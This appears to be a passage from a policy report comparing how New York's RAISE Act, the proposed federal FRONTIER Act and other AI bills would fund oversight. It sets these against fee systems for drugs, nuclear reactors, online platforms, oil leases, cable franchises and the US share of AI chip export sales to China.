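New York would charge developers for more of the government's work. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers it.

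New York charges large frontier developers under section 1428 of its General Business Law, which the State Senate publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

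Much of this closely resembles the FRONTIER Act. Both require disclosure of owners with at least 5% of a private company or 50% of a public one, and both require three contact people. The federal drafters probably worked from New York's law, which came four months earlier, but they narrowed the charge. New York's assessments pay for "administering the obligations imposed by this article". The article is the whole of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which includes transparency requirements, incident reporting and rulemaking as well as registration. New York can also recover indirect costs, which would normally include a share of expenses such as rent and computer systems.

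#### How much each developer will pay

The department must divide its costs in "pro rata shares", but the law does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year. In the earlier example, four of the five developers have more than $500 million in revenue. An equal split would charge each of them $1.25 million. A split by revenue would charge developer A about $2.8 million and developer D about $83,000.

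The statute gives no dollar amount for 2027, and the department does not appear to have published one. The way it already charges licensed virtual-currency firms for the cost of supervising them is a useful guide to what it might do. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, the department divides part of that cost by sorting firms into small, medium and large categories, once by the value of the currency they hold for customers and again by the number of their New York transactions. An AI version might use revenue or the number of users in the state.

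The department sends virtual-currency firms five bills for each fiscal year, according to the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Billing and Assessment Process*. Four are quarterly and based on the estimated budget. The fifth corrects the total once the department knows what it spent. A firm with a licence for any part of a quarter pays for the whole quarter. New York's fiscal year ends on March 31, so if the department billed AI developers the same way, their first quarterly bill would cover January to March 2027.

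#### Penalties and limits

A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, can owe $1,000 a day. The penalty for not paying an assessment is "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean that a late payer owes double, or only that the office can collect the debt. On the second reading, the clause gives a company little reason to pay on time, although operating without paying is unlawful and other penalties in the act may apply.

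The assessments probably cannot pay for model testing. In November 2026 Hochul established a state research centre to examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The RAISE Act imposes duties on developers but does not set up a state testing programme, so the centre's budget would be hard to count as a cost of administering the act. It is also unclear whether the assessments can pay for the AI enforcement unit that Attorney General Letitia James announced on November 17, because her office is separate from the department that issues them.

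If the FRONTIER Act passed, New York might lose the charge. Section 9 would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, and the requirements it covers include registration. New York could argue that its obligations are not new because they predate the act, but that argument seems weak because the section applies to enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The section has no end date, whereas an earlier draft from the same sponsors would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

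### Laws and bills that rely on public money

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no registration fee or assessment. Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which handles the reports out of its own budget. A company pays the state only if it breaks the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Their main new expense will presumably be the auditor's fee, none of which will go to the state.

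The main proposal in Congress to spend public money on review came from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft reportedly included $100 million a year for CAISI, which is more than six times CAISI's current budget and somewhat more than the Institute for Progress estimates it needs.

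The FRONTIER Act includes only one part of that draft, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* notes. It omits the $100 million for CAISI. Sponsors often split a large draft to give each piece a better chance of passing, and the funding could return in another bill. But if the FRONTIER Act passed alone, Commerce would get the new duties without the money. Even the original draft could not have guaranteed the $100 million, because Congress normally authorizes spending in one law and provides the money in a separate appropriation, which can be smaller.

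Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they took part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, 100 times the FRONTIER Act's penalty for failing to register. The bill has the most demanding government review of the current federal proposals here, but developers would pay no fee for the testing, so the department would depend on Congress for money.

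#### Earlier licensing proposals

Some older proposals linked fees to stricter oversight. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that would have required developers of the most dangerous systems to get permits from a new federal agency and pay fees with their applications. This was much closer to licensing in the strict sense, since the agency could have refused a permit. Congress did not adopt the bill.

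California came closer to adopting a fee the same year. An early version of SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' safety certifications and charge fees for them. The bill explicitly capped the fees at the reasonable cost of the work, which the FRONTIER Act does not do. Legislators removed the division before passing the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, left out both the division and the fees.

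### Whether the reviewer can meet its deadline

The best practical argument for charging developers is that fees can fund the staff needed to review their models. A legislature can order an agency to review every frontier model within 30 days, but the order achieves little if the agency lacks the staff.

Suppose an agency has two testing teams, and each model takes one team 30 days. The agency can review 24 models a year. Even if that is enough for the year's total, reviews can be delayed because developers watch their competitors and often release models close together. If three companies submit models in the same week, one of them waits 30 days for a free team and gets its answer on day 60.

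The law then needs a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. If the developer may release its model anyway, an understaffed agency lets untested models through, and the public may wrongly assume that someone has checked them. If the developer must keep waiting, it loses sales because the agency is short of staff. For developer A in the earlier example, a 30-day delay to a new model would cost almost $280 million in sales. A third testing team of 20 people at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, so developer A would be better off paying for the whole team itself.

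Nothing in the June order's voluntary framework lets the government hold a model past the 30 days. As written, then, a shortage of testers would make testing less thorough but would not lengthen the wait.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would put Commerce under much more time pressure. The Secretary could suspend a model at once with a provisional order, but the order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order with written findings and, if Commerce had published relevant testing methods, a technical assessment using them.

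If Commerce missed the 45-day limit, the suspension would end. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts, and could issue a final order only while a provisional one was in force. Even a final order would last only 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The department could therefore lose its power over a model it still considered dangerous if it had too few evaluators, and the registration fee could not pay for any of them.

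The IVO requirement avoids part of this problem because private firms can offer higher salaries than the government. The bill's drafters also tried to avoid imposing the requirement before anyone could meet it, so it would begin one year after Commerce first licensed an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". Read literally, though, the bill would begin that year for every very large developer once Commerce licensed one small IVO with room for one client. If no other IVO became available within the year, the remaining developers would be unable to comply and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, or developers would bid against each other for the only IVO.

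The drafters seem to have recognised this risk, as Section 7 would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entering the market. The first report would be due a year after enactment, but Commerce might take most of that year to write its rules and license any IVOs, so the report could well arrive before much of a market exists.

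New York's AI oversight office was slow to start, getting its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, the office had opened registration by mid-November, and developers had until January 1 to register. A very small staff can probably manage a register of a few companies, but it would have much more trouble handling a serious incident report from each of them in the same week.

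Fees help with capacity only if the agency can spend the money, the agency can hire, and the fee covers the work that is short of staff. The FRONTIER Act does not specify whether Commerce could keep its fees or would have to pass them to the Treasury. Extra money might also do little for hiring if ordinary civil-service pay limits still applied. New York's assessment meets the third condition for most of its office's work, but the FRONTIER Act's fee clearly does not.

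### The charges compared

The table includes the proposals that would use public money, since they show what developers would not pay for.

| Text | Who pays | Base | Amount | Who receives it | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, registration (House bill) | Large frontier developers | Cost of running the register | Not set | Commerce Department | $10,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (House bill) | Large frontier developers | Contract with the auditor | Market price | Private auditor | Up to $1 million a day for having no audit |
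| FRONTIER Act, IVO (House bill) | Very large frontier developers, presumably | Contract with the IVO | Market price | Private IVO | Up to $1 million a day for having no IVO |
| RAISE Act (New York law, effective January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developers | Cost of administering the whole act, in pro rata shares | No 2027 figure in the statute | Department of Financial Services | An amount equal to the sum owed; $1,000 a day for not filing |
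| SB 53 (California law) | The state | State budget | No fee | State agencies | No fee to enforce |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Federal taxpayers | Appropriations | Reportedly $100 million a year | CAISI | No fee to enforce |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (Senate bill, 2025) | Federal taxpayers | Appropriations | No fee | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day for avoiding the testing programme |

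## What other industries pay for review and permission

Drug companies, nuclear plants and large online platforms already pay the agencies that oversee them. Their fee systems deal with questions that New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act leave open, such as how to divide a regulator's costs and who makes up a shortfall. The closest precedents for a revenue share are the percentages of sales that oil companies and cable operators pay. Those payments are for publicly owned oil and for running wires along public streets, not for safety reviews.

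| Charge | Current rate | What sets the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US prescription drug fees | $4,600,753 per application with clinical data; $416,857 a year per approved product | The cost of drug review |
| US nuclear fees | $337 an hour, or $154 for advanced reactor applicants; $5,554,000 a year per power reactor | The regulator's budget, minus some exclusions |
| EU Digital Services Act fee | A share of costs based on user numbers, up to 0.05% of worldwide net income | The cost of supervision |
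| UK Online Safety Act fee | Probably 0.02–0.03% of qualifying worldwide revenue | The cost of regulation |
| US onshore oil and gas royalty | At least 12.5% of the value of production on new leases | The value of the oil and gas |
| US cable franchise fee | Up to 5% of gross revenue from cable service | The operator's sales |

### Prescription drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States, so its approval is a license in the strict sense. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) first allowed the agency to charge for reviewing drugs.

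A drug company pays an application fee when it asks for approval, then a yearly programme fee for each approved product. The application fee is halved if the application doesn't need clinical data. The rates in the table took effect on October 1, 2026, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

FDA starts with the amount it needs to raise and works back to a price. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the whole calculation for the previous year:

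1. FDA took a base of $1.434 billion from the formula in the law.
2. It added $72.2 million for inflation, $4 million for hiring and retention, $4.9 million for new positions and $40.6 million for other direct costs. The total was $1.556 billion.
3. It divided 20% of the total, $311.2 million, by the 66.469 applications it expected. Each full application fee was therefore $4,682,003.
4. It divided the other 80%, $1.245 billion, by 2,815 approved products, which made the programme fee $442,213.

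The expected number of applications is a ten-year average in which an application that needs no clinical data counts as half. The yearly figure ranged from almost 82 in 2015 to about 45 in 2022. If only 45 had arrived in 2026, FDA would have been short by about $100 million, or 6% of its total fee income. If it had relied on application fees alone, it would have lost almost a third of that income. Programme fees, which provide 80% of fee income, are much steadier, and FDA keeps a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' spending.

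The application fee is due on submission, and FDA does not accept an application until the company has paid everything it owes. For programme fees, FDA published the new rates on July 30, 2026 and emailed invoices on August 18, with payment due by October 1. A bill that is 30 days late becomes an ordinary debt to the government.

Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, total fees cannot exceed the cost of drug review. The FDA refunds 75% of a company's application fee if it refuses to accept the application for review, but nothing if it reviews the drug and turns it down. The company can then resubmit the same drug without paying again. A business with fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market pays nothing for its first application.

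Only approved products owe the programme fee, so each approval adds a payer. The total FDA collects stays the same, because the agency divides a fixed sum among those products. The capped levy in the earlier invented example works similarly.

#### Deadlines and renewal

Drug companies wanted faster decisions in return for the fees they paid. In 1992 FDA and the industry agreed on yearly performance goals, which they put in letters separate from the law. FDA hired nearly 600 reviewers to meet the goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. For most new kinds of drug, the goal is now to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six months, both counted from the end of a 60-day filing period.

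The FDA met or exceeded eight of its ten review goals in fiscal 2025. When it misses one, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, by contrast, a suspension would lapse if Commerce ran out of time. A drug company therefore has a much stronger reason to pay for more reviewers than an AI developer would have under that bill.

The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them. FDA opened the current round of negotiations with a public meeting in July 2025 and published a proposed agreement for 2028–2032 in August 2026. It must send Congress a final version by January 15, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The existing authority to collect the fees ends in September 2027. The president signed the last renewal on September 30, 2022, the final day of the old agreement.

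The new proposal keeps the same review goals for new drugs (RAPS, *PDUFA VIII*) but would let FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). Makers of generic drugs negotiate a separate agreement, and their 2026 proposal would set up four types of meeting, each with its own deadline for FDA's written response (Holland & Knight, 2026).

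AI changes a lot in five years. A five-year fee agreement signed on the same day as the 2022 drug renewal would predate ChatGPT by two months and still be in force. An AI law would need either a shorter cycle or a formula that adjusts fees to the workload every year, as FDA's does.

#### Making Congress keep paying

Lawmakers may be tempted to cut an agency's public funding when it collects fees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Medical Product User Fee Reauthorization* (2017), all of FDA's medical-product fees are meant to add to public funding, not replace it. The drug fee law has two safeguards for this purpose.

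First, FDA must refund the fees if Congress appropriates less for its salaries and expenses than it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. An appropriation one dollar below that level could cost the agency about $1.5 billion. Second, FDA can spend the fees only if it also spends about as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The 1997 baseline is low, though. Drug review cost $1.77 billion in 2024, and fees now pay for most of it.

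The same law reserves the fee money for drug review and lets FDA keep unspent money for later years. But FDA can collect and spend only as much as Congress allows in each year's appropriations.

For AI, Congress could use CAISI's $15 million budget as the baseline and require refunds if public funding fell below it. This would give developers some assurance that their fees paid for extra testing. But if CAISI then depended on $100 million in fees, a small cut to its public funding would trigger refunds and close most of the programme, and an opponent of AI testing could use the safeguard to do this deliberately.

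#### What counts as an application

An agency that used the drug fee system for AI would have to decide what counts as one application. A drug application covers a defined product for stated uses, but developers release AI models in several versions and keep changing them. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, so Anthropic could have argued that the two needed only one application, while the agency might have wanted two.

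FDA charges no application fee for a "supplement", a request to change a drug it has already approved. An AI law could similarly charge for a new model and review its later versions for free, unless a change was large enough to require a new risk assessment. The FRONTIER Act would already require Commerce to write criteria for deciding when a change is that large.

If a $100 million testing programme used FDA's 20/80 split, with 20 new models a year and 40 models on the market, a developer would pay $1 million to submit a model and $2 million a year for each model it sold. The yearly fee might persuade a small developer to retire an old model, but it would hardly matter to a company of Anthropic's size. The split would work less well in the first year or two, when few models would have completed testing and become subject to the yearly fee.

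#### A fee for voluntary review

The June 2026 framework for AI testing is voluntary, so it is hard to fund with fees. Congress faced the same problem in 2007, when it wanted drug companies to pay the FDA for optional advice on television advertisements before they aired.

Under the scheme in the U.S. Code, each company told FDA how many advertisements it would submit the next year. The company was then legally committed to paying for that number, and additional advertisements cost 50% more. The basic fee could not exceed $83,000 in the first year. Companies also had to pay into a reserve, and if FDA did not receive at least $11.25 million in total by the starting deadline, it had to return all the money and cancel the programme.

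FDA never started the reviews, because Congress did not authorise it to collect the fees in that year's appropriations. The design is still useful. If AI developers made binding commitments a year ahead, CAISI could hire testers with some confidence that it could pay them. A minimum would also stop the government from starting a programme on one developer's money. Developers could still leave the next year, so CAISI might hesitate to give a major payer bad news.

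### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American reactors. The law requires it to recover roughly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) starts from a budget of $971.5 million. The NRC subtracts $152.6 million that taxpayers cover, including the cost of fee exemptions for non-profit educational institutions and discounts for small businesses. After small billing adjustments, it has $818.8 million to collect in fees.

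The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first charges for work it does for a particular company, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant, and expects these service fees to bring in $188.2 million. It then divides the remaining $630.6 million among licence holders as annual fees. Licence holders for the 95 power reactors pay $527.6 million of this, or $5,554,000 per reactor. The NRC generally bills service fees quarterly and collects large annual fees in quarterly instalments.

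The NRC sets its hourly rate by dividing $788.9 million for salaries, support and overhead by the 2,343,090 hours it expects its staff to spend directly on regulatory work. The result is $337. About $154 of that pays for the salaries and benefits of the people doing the work, and most of the rest pays for managers, offices, computer systems and other support.

Losing staff can make reviews more expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission budgeted for about 121 fewer full-time staff in direct work in 2026 than in 2025, mostly because of resignations. Its overhead barely changed but was spread over fewer hours of direct work, so the hourly rate rose from $318 to $337. An AI testing agency could easily have the same problem, since its specialists can earn more in the private sector and its secure facilities would cost the same with fewer staff.

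#### The lower rate for new designs

Companies applying to build advanced reactors pay $154 an hour for certain work. Congress created this lower rate in a 2024 law, and it took effect in October 2025. The rate covers the salaries and benefits of the reactor staff who do the review, but not overhead. Taxpayers pay $19.4 million of the difference in 2026.

A similar discount could help smaller AI developers, and it would be more precise than exempting everyone below a revenue threshold. Twenty testers spending 30 days on a model would work about 3,360 hours. The developer would owe $1.13 million at the NRC's full rate or about $517,000 at the discounted rate. The agency would still recover its testers' pay from every company.

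#### Limits on the bill

Hourly fees reward slow reviews, or at least don't penalize them. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and enforce them with fee caps. The caps took effect in August 2026 and apply to requests that end in a final safety evaluation. The deadlines will come in a later rule. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* reports that companies will now know, before they apply, the most they could owe.

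When a review takes longer than the cap allows, the extra cost would probably go into other companies' annual fees, unless Congress covered it, because the NRC must recover nearly all its budget. Spread across 95 reactors, a single overrun would be too small to notice, but if only a few AI developers shared an agency's costs, each would pay a noticeable part of its competitors' overruns.

#### Whether AI has enough payers

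The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) hourly service fees could transfer to AI fairly well, because hours are easier to define than applications. An agency would need accurate timesheets and a rule for charging for computing, which might cost more than its staff. The NRC generally bills outside contractors' costs separately from its hourly rate, and an AI agency could do the same with computing.

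The annual fee is harder to copy because it needs many stable, broadly similar payers. Reactors run for decades, and if one closed while the NRC's budget stayed the same, the other 94 would each pay about 1% more. If five AI developers split a fixed budget equally and one left the market, each of the others would pay 25% more. AI developers also differ in size far more than reactors do, so an equal annual charge would be less fair.

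### Online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these services directly and charges their owners for the cost.

Each year the Commission estimates its costs, counts each service's average monthly users and divides the costs among the services accordingly. It caps each provider's share at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income for the previous year, then issues a decision with the final amount and collects the money. The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) gives 0.05% as the fee itself, but a provider pays that much only if its share of the costs reaches the cap.

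Net income means profit, so a company that loses money pays nothing. Meta and TikTok complained that this put too much of the burden on profitable companies while rivals with many users avoided it, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. If two platforms of equal size together cost €10 million to supervise, each would owe €5 million. But if one made a loss and the Commission moved its share to the other, the profitable platform would owe the full €10 million. The sums are still small for companies like these. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

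#### The 2025 judgments

Meta and TikTok won on a narrower point on September 10, 2025, when the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their 2023 fees. The Commission had issued those decisions in November 2023. It had used a common method for counting users, which relied on data from outside companies, and had attached that method to the individual decisions.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the judges held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. A delegated act is a general rule that the European Parliament or the member governments can block, but they cannot block an individual fee decision.

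The court found no error in the duty to pay. It let the annulled decisions stand for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly and issue new decisions. The Commission called this a "formal correction" and did not have to return the 2023 fees in the meantime.

The parties had two months and ten days to appeal. If nobody did, the judgments became final around November 20, 2025, and the Commission had a year from then to adopt the new method. It is unclear whether the Commission appealed or met that deadline. If it did neither, Meta and TikTok would have a good argument for getting their 2023 fees back.

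New York could have a similar problem because the RAISE Act doesn't specify how to divide the cost. The Department of Financial Services would be in a stronger position if it published a rule setting the division before it sent the first bill.

#### Users and profit as a basis for AI fees

User numbers work much better as a basis for fees on AI chatbots than on models sold to other businesses. OpenAI can count the people who log in to ChatGPT, but Anthropic cannot count everyone who uses another company's product built on Claude, and nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run themselves. Counting users led to the dispute over Meta and TikTok's fees, even though their users mostly have accounts.

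A ceiling based on profit would cause even more trouble, because Anthropic's net loss would reduce its fee to zero. If only one developer in the scheme made a profit, of $100 billion, the ceiling would limit the agency's total income to $50 million.

### The British variant

Britain bases its online safety fees on revenue, so companies can owe them even when they make a loss. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator, Ofcom, is responsible for the safety of social media, search and some other online services. *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* requires the fees to cover Ofcom's yearly costs but not exceed them, so that taxpayers pay nothing.

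A provider pays Ofcom an online safety fee if its qualifying worldwide revenue is at least £250 million, unless it earns less than £10 million from British users, according to Ofcom's *Online safety fees*. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall accepted the £250 million threshold that Ofcom recommended, in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025).

Companies had to report their revenue by April 11, 2026. Ofcom divides its costs by the combined revenue of all paying companies and charges each company the resulting percentage of its revenue. This percentage is the levy divided by revenue in the earlier formulas. Ofcom expected a first-year rate of 0.02–0.03% but could not confirm it until it had every company's figures, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. If Ofcom collects too much, it carries the surplus into the next year, as Taylor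 Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026) notes.

At those rates, an AI developer with Anthropic's current sales of $67.8 billion a year would pay between $13.6 million and $20.3 million. But Ofcom bases its 2026/27 charges on revenue from 2024. With the same delay, Anthropic would pay about $1 million for 2027/28, based on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The delay hardly matters for a mature company, but it would shift much of the cost of AI testing from the fastest-growing developers to the others.

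The British definition of revenue might help decide how much of Google's revenue to count, because it includes only revenue connected with the regulated parts of a service. Google and the regulator could still disagree about Gemini's share of Search revenue. If they disagreed over $10 billion of revenue, the payment would change by only $3 million at a rate of 0.03%, and both sides might settle quickly. At 15%, the payment would change by $1.5 billion.

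This is probably the easiest cost-recovery model to adapt to frontier AI. It doesn't require counting AI models or users, and it works for unprofitable companies. It mainly requires a workable definition of AI revenue and more recent figures.

### Oil and gas on federal land

The federal government owns the oil and gas under much of the land it manages and lets companies extract and sell them in return for a royalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Revenues and Disbursements from Oil and Natural Gas Leases* (2026) identifies the Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, as the main agency in charge of onshore leases.

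The bureau usually auctions the right to drill on a piece of land. The winner pays its bid, known as a bonus, and then a yearly rent. Once the well produces oil or gas, the company reports how much it has extracted and sold, and pays a monthly royalty to another Interior Department office. Royalties make up most of the government's income from leases, according to Resources for the Future's *New Cuts to Oil and Gas Royalty Rates in Budget Reconciliation*.

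Congress can change the royalty rate. It raised the onshore minimum from 12.5% to 16.67% in 2022. A 2025 law restored the 12.5% minimum, according to IPAA's *Coalition Comments on Revisions to Regulations Regarding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing*. The reduction saves a company about $417,000 on oil worth $10 million. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which opposes the cut, estimates in *By the Numbers* that the public will lose about $1 billion on the leases sold since the 2025 law. It puts total revenue from onshore oil and gas leases at about $7.6 billion in fiscal 2024.

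None of these amounts depends on how much the government spends inspecting wells. The bureau has charged a separate, fixed fee to process each drilling permit application. Oil companies therefore pay for the review and for the oil under different rules, and the review costs far less.

A company also knows the royalty rate before it bids. A higher rate makes the lease worth less to it, so it offers a smaller bonus. Much of the royalty therefore comes out of the value of the oil rather than the company's normal profit. A charge on a finished AI model would be different, because the developer would already have spent its money on training and could no longer offset the charge by paying less for its chips.

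A royalty on frontier models would need a public resource that the developer extracts and sells, a way to measure how much of it is in each sale, and terms that both sides agree on before the main investment. Oil is easy to measure by the barrel, but if the supposed resource were public data or publicly funded research, nobody could easily tell how much of a Claude subscription came from it.

### Cable television

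Cable operators run their wires along public streets. Under the U.S. Code, they generally need a franchise, a permit from a local or state authority, to provide cable service. That authority can ask for proof that an operator has the money, technical skill and legal qualifications to provide the service.

The authority can also charge a franchise fee, which the U.S. Code's *Franchise fees* caps at 5% of the operator's gross revenue from cable service in any 12 months. The authority writes the rate into the franchise. The operator calculates the fee from its local cable revenue, often pays it quarterly, and usually has to let the authority audit its figures.

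Cable operators and cities have disputed even the meaning of "gross revenue" in court. Operators often recover the fee by adding it to customers' bills, and the two sides disagreed over whether that money counts as revenue. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it does. If an operator charges $100 for cable and passes on the full 5% fee, the fee is therefore $5.26, which is 5% of the $105.26 total. The same question would come up under a revenue share on AI if developers passed the charge on to customers.

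The revenue that a fee applies to can also shrink as technology changes. Cable operators now sell internet access over the same wires, but they owe no franchise fee on it because it is not cable service. When a household cancels its television package and keeps its internet connection, the city loses its 5% even though the wire is still there. A law that charged for sales of "frontier models" could similarly lose revenue if developers moved customers to products outside the definition.

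#### Permission and payment in the same hands

Cable franchising is the closest of these systems to the arrangement that worries critics of paid AI clearance. The same authority decides whether a company can operate and receives a share of its sales. That authority could demand a high price from an operator that has no other way to reach its customers.

Congress dealt with this mainly by capping the rate a city can negotiate at 5%. Federal law also limits a city's power to refuse a franchise, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) explained in a 2019 order. Cities had been asking for in-kind contributions, such as free cable service for public buildings, on top of the 5%. In the same order, the FCC decided that most of these contributions count towards the 5%. A federal court later agreed in principle, but said that cities should value the contributions at their cost to the operator.

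This could matter for AI because developers already contribute a lot in kind. If a law capped only cash payments, an official could ask for free use of a model instead.

The fee is hard to copy mainly because AI has no equivalent to the street. A city owns its streets, has to repair them after construction, and has limited room for wires. A developer releases a model through data centres and networks that are mostly private. People dispute whether the developer uses some other public asset, but testing the model does not create one. The fee would fit much better if a developer trained a model on a federal supercomputer, or on data that only the government held. The government could then write a share of sales into the contract before training began.

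## The US government's share of AI chip sales to China

Chip exports are the closest the AI industry has come to paying a share of revenue for a government licence. Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that design many of the leading AI processors, need US export licences to sell their advanced chips in China. In 2025 President Trump said the government would grant licences and take a percentage of the sales. The rate, the chips covered and the method of collection have changed since then, and the government has probably received far less than the announcements implied.

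### From a ban to a 15% share

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could sell in China without breaking American export rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence, on national security grounds, to sell the H20 and AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, to China, which stopped sales of both there. The licence requirement did not include a charge.

The US license requirement for H20 exports to China left Nvidia with chips it could not sell. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library. It also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, TrendForce (2025) reported.

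In July both companies said that the US government would let them resume sales. It issued the licences in August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the deal, that the companies had agreed to pay 15% of their revenue from selling the two chips in China to secure the licences. Trump confirmed the 15% share at a press conference on August 11 and said he had first wanted 20%, according to the Associated Press (2025).

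TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue* cites a Financial Times report that the government would issue licences only if the companies agreed to pay, and that officials had not decided what to do with the money. If that is right, the companies exchanged a share of their revenue for the licences.

But the government does not seem to have put the 15% into any binding document. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees under oath on December 2, 2026 that officials had expressed "an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay. He said he had told the officials it would not, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", as quoted in News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026).

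Teter's refusal does not prove that Nvidia never paid anything. The amount at stake was only about $7.5 million, which is 15 percent of the roughly $50 million in H20 sales that Nvidia had reported under the licences by November 2025. It is unclear whether AMD paid anything.

Those $50 million of sales cast doubt on the claim that payment was a condition. If Teter's account is accurate, Nvidia used the licences while refusing to pay. Officials may have demanded the money but not enforced the demand, perhaps because they had no legal means of collecting it.

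### The 25% share and the tariff

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, and that the government would take 25%. Huang later told the House committees that Trump had asked for 50%, Huang had suggested 15%, and Trump had decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Nothing in this account suggests that anyone calculated the rate from the cost of issuing licences or the risk of the exports.

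The administration then took two legal steps on consecutive days in January 2026. On January 13 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy to consider applications to sell the H200 and AMD's MI325X in China case by case. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) does not list payment among these conditions.

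On January 14 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Chips for American data centres, startups and consumer products are exempt, according to Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* (2026).

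A tariff on imports seems an odd way to charge for exports, but it works because of the route the chips take:

1. A manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the chip.
2. The export licence requires an inspection in the United States, so Nvidia brings the chip into the country.
3. Nvidia owes the 25% tariff when the chip enters.
4. After the inspection, Nvidia ships the chip to the Chinese customer and does not get the tariff back.

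The last step matters because importers can often claim a refund, called a drawback, on goods they later export. The proclamation rules this out, according to EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). If Nvidia could claim a drawback, the government would have to return most of the money.

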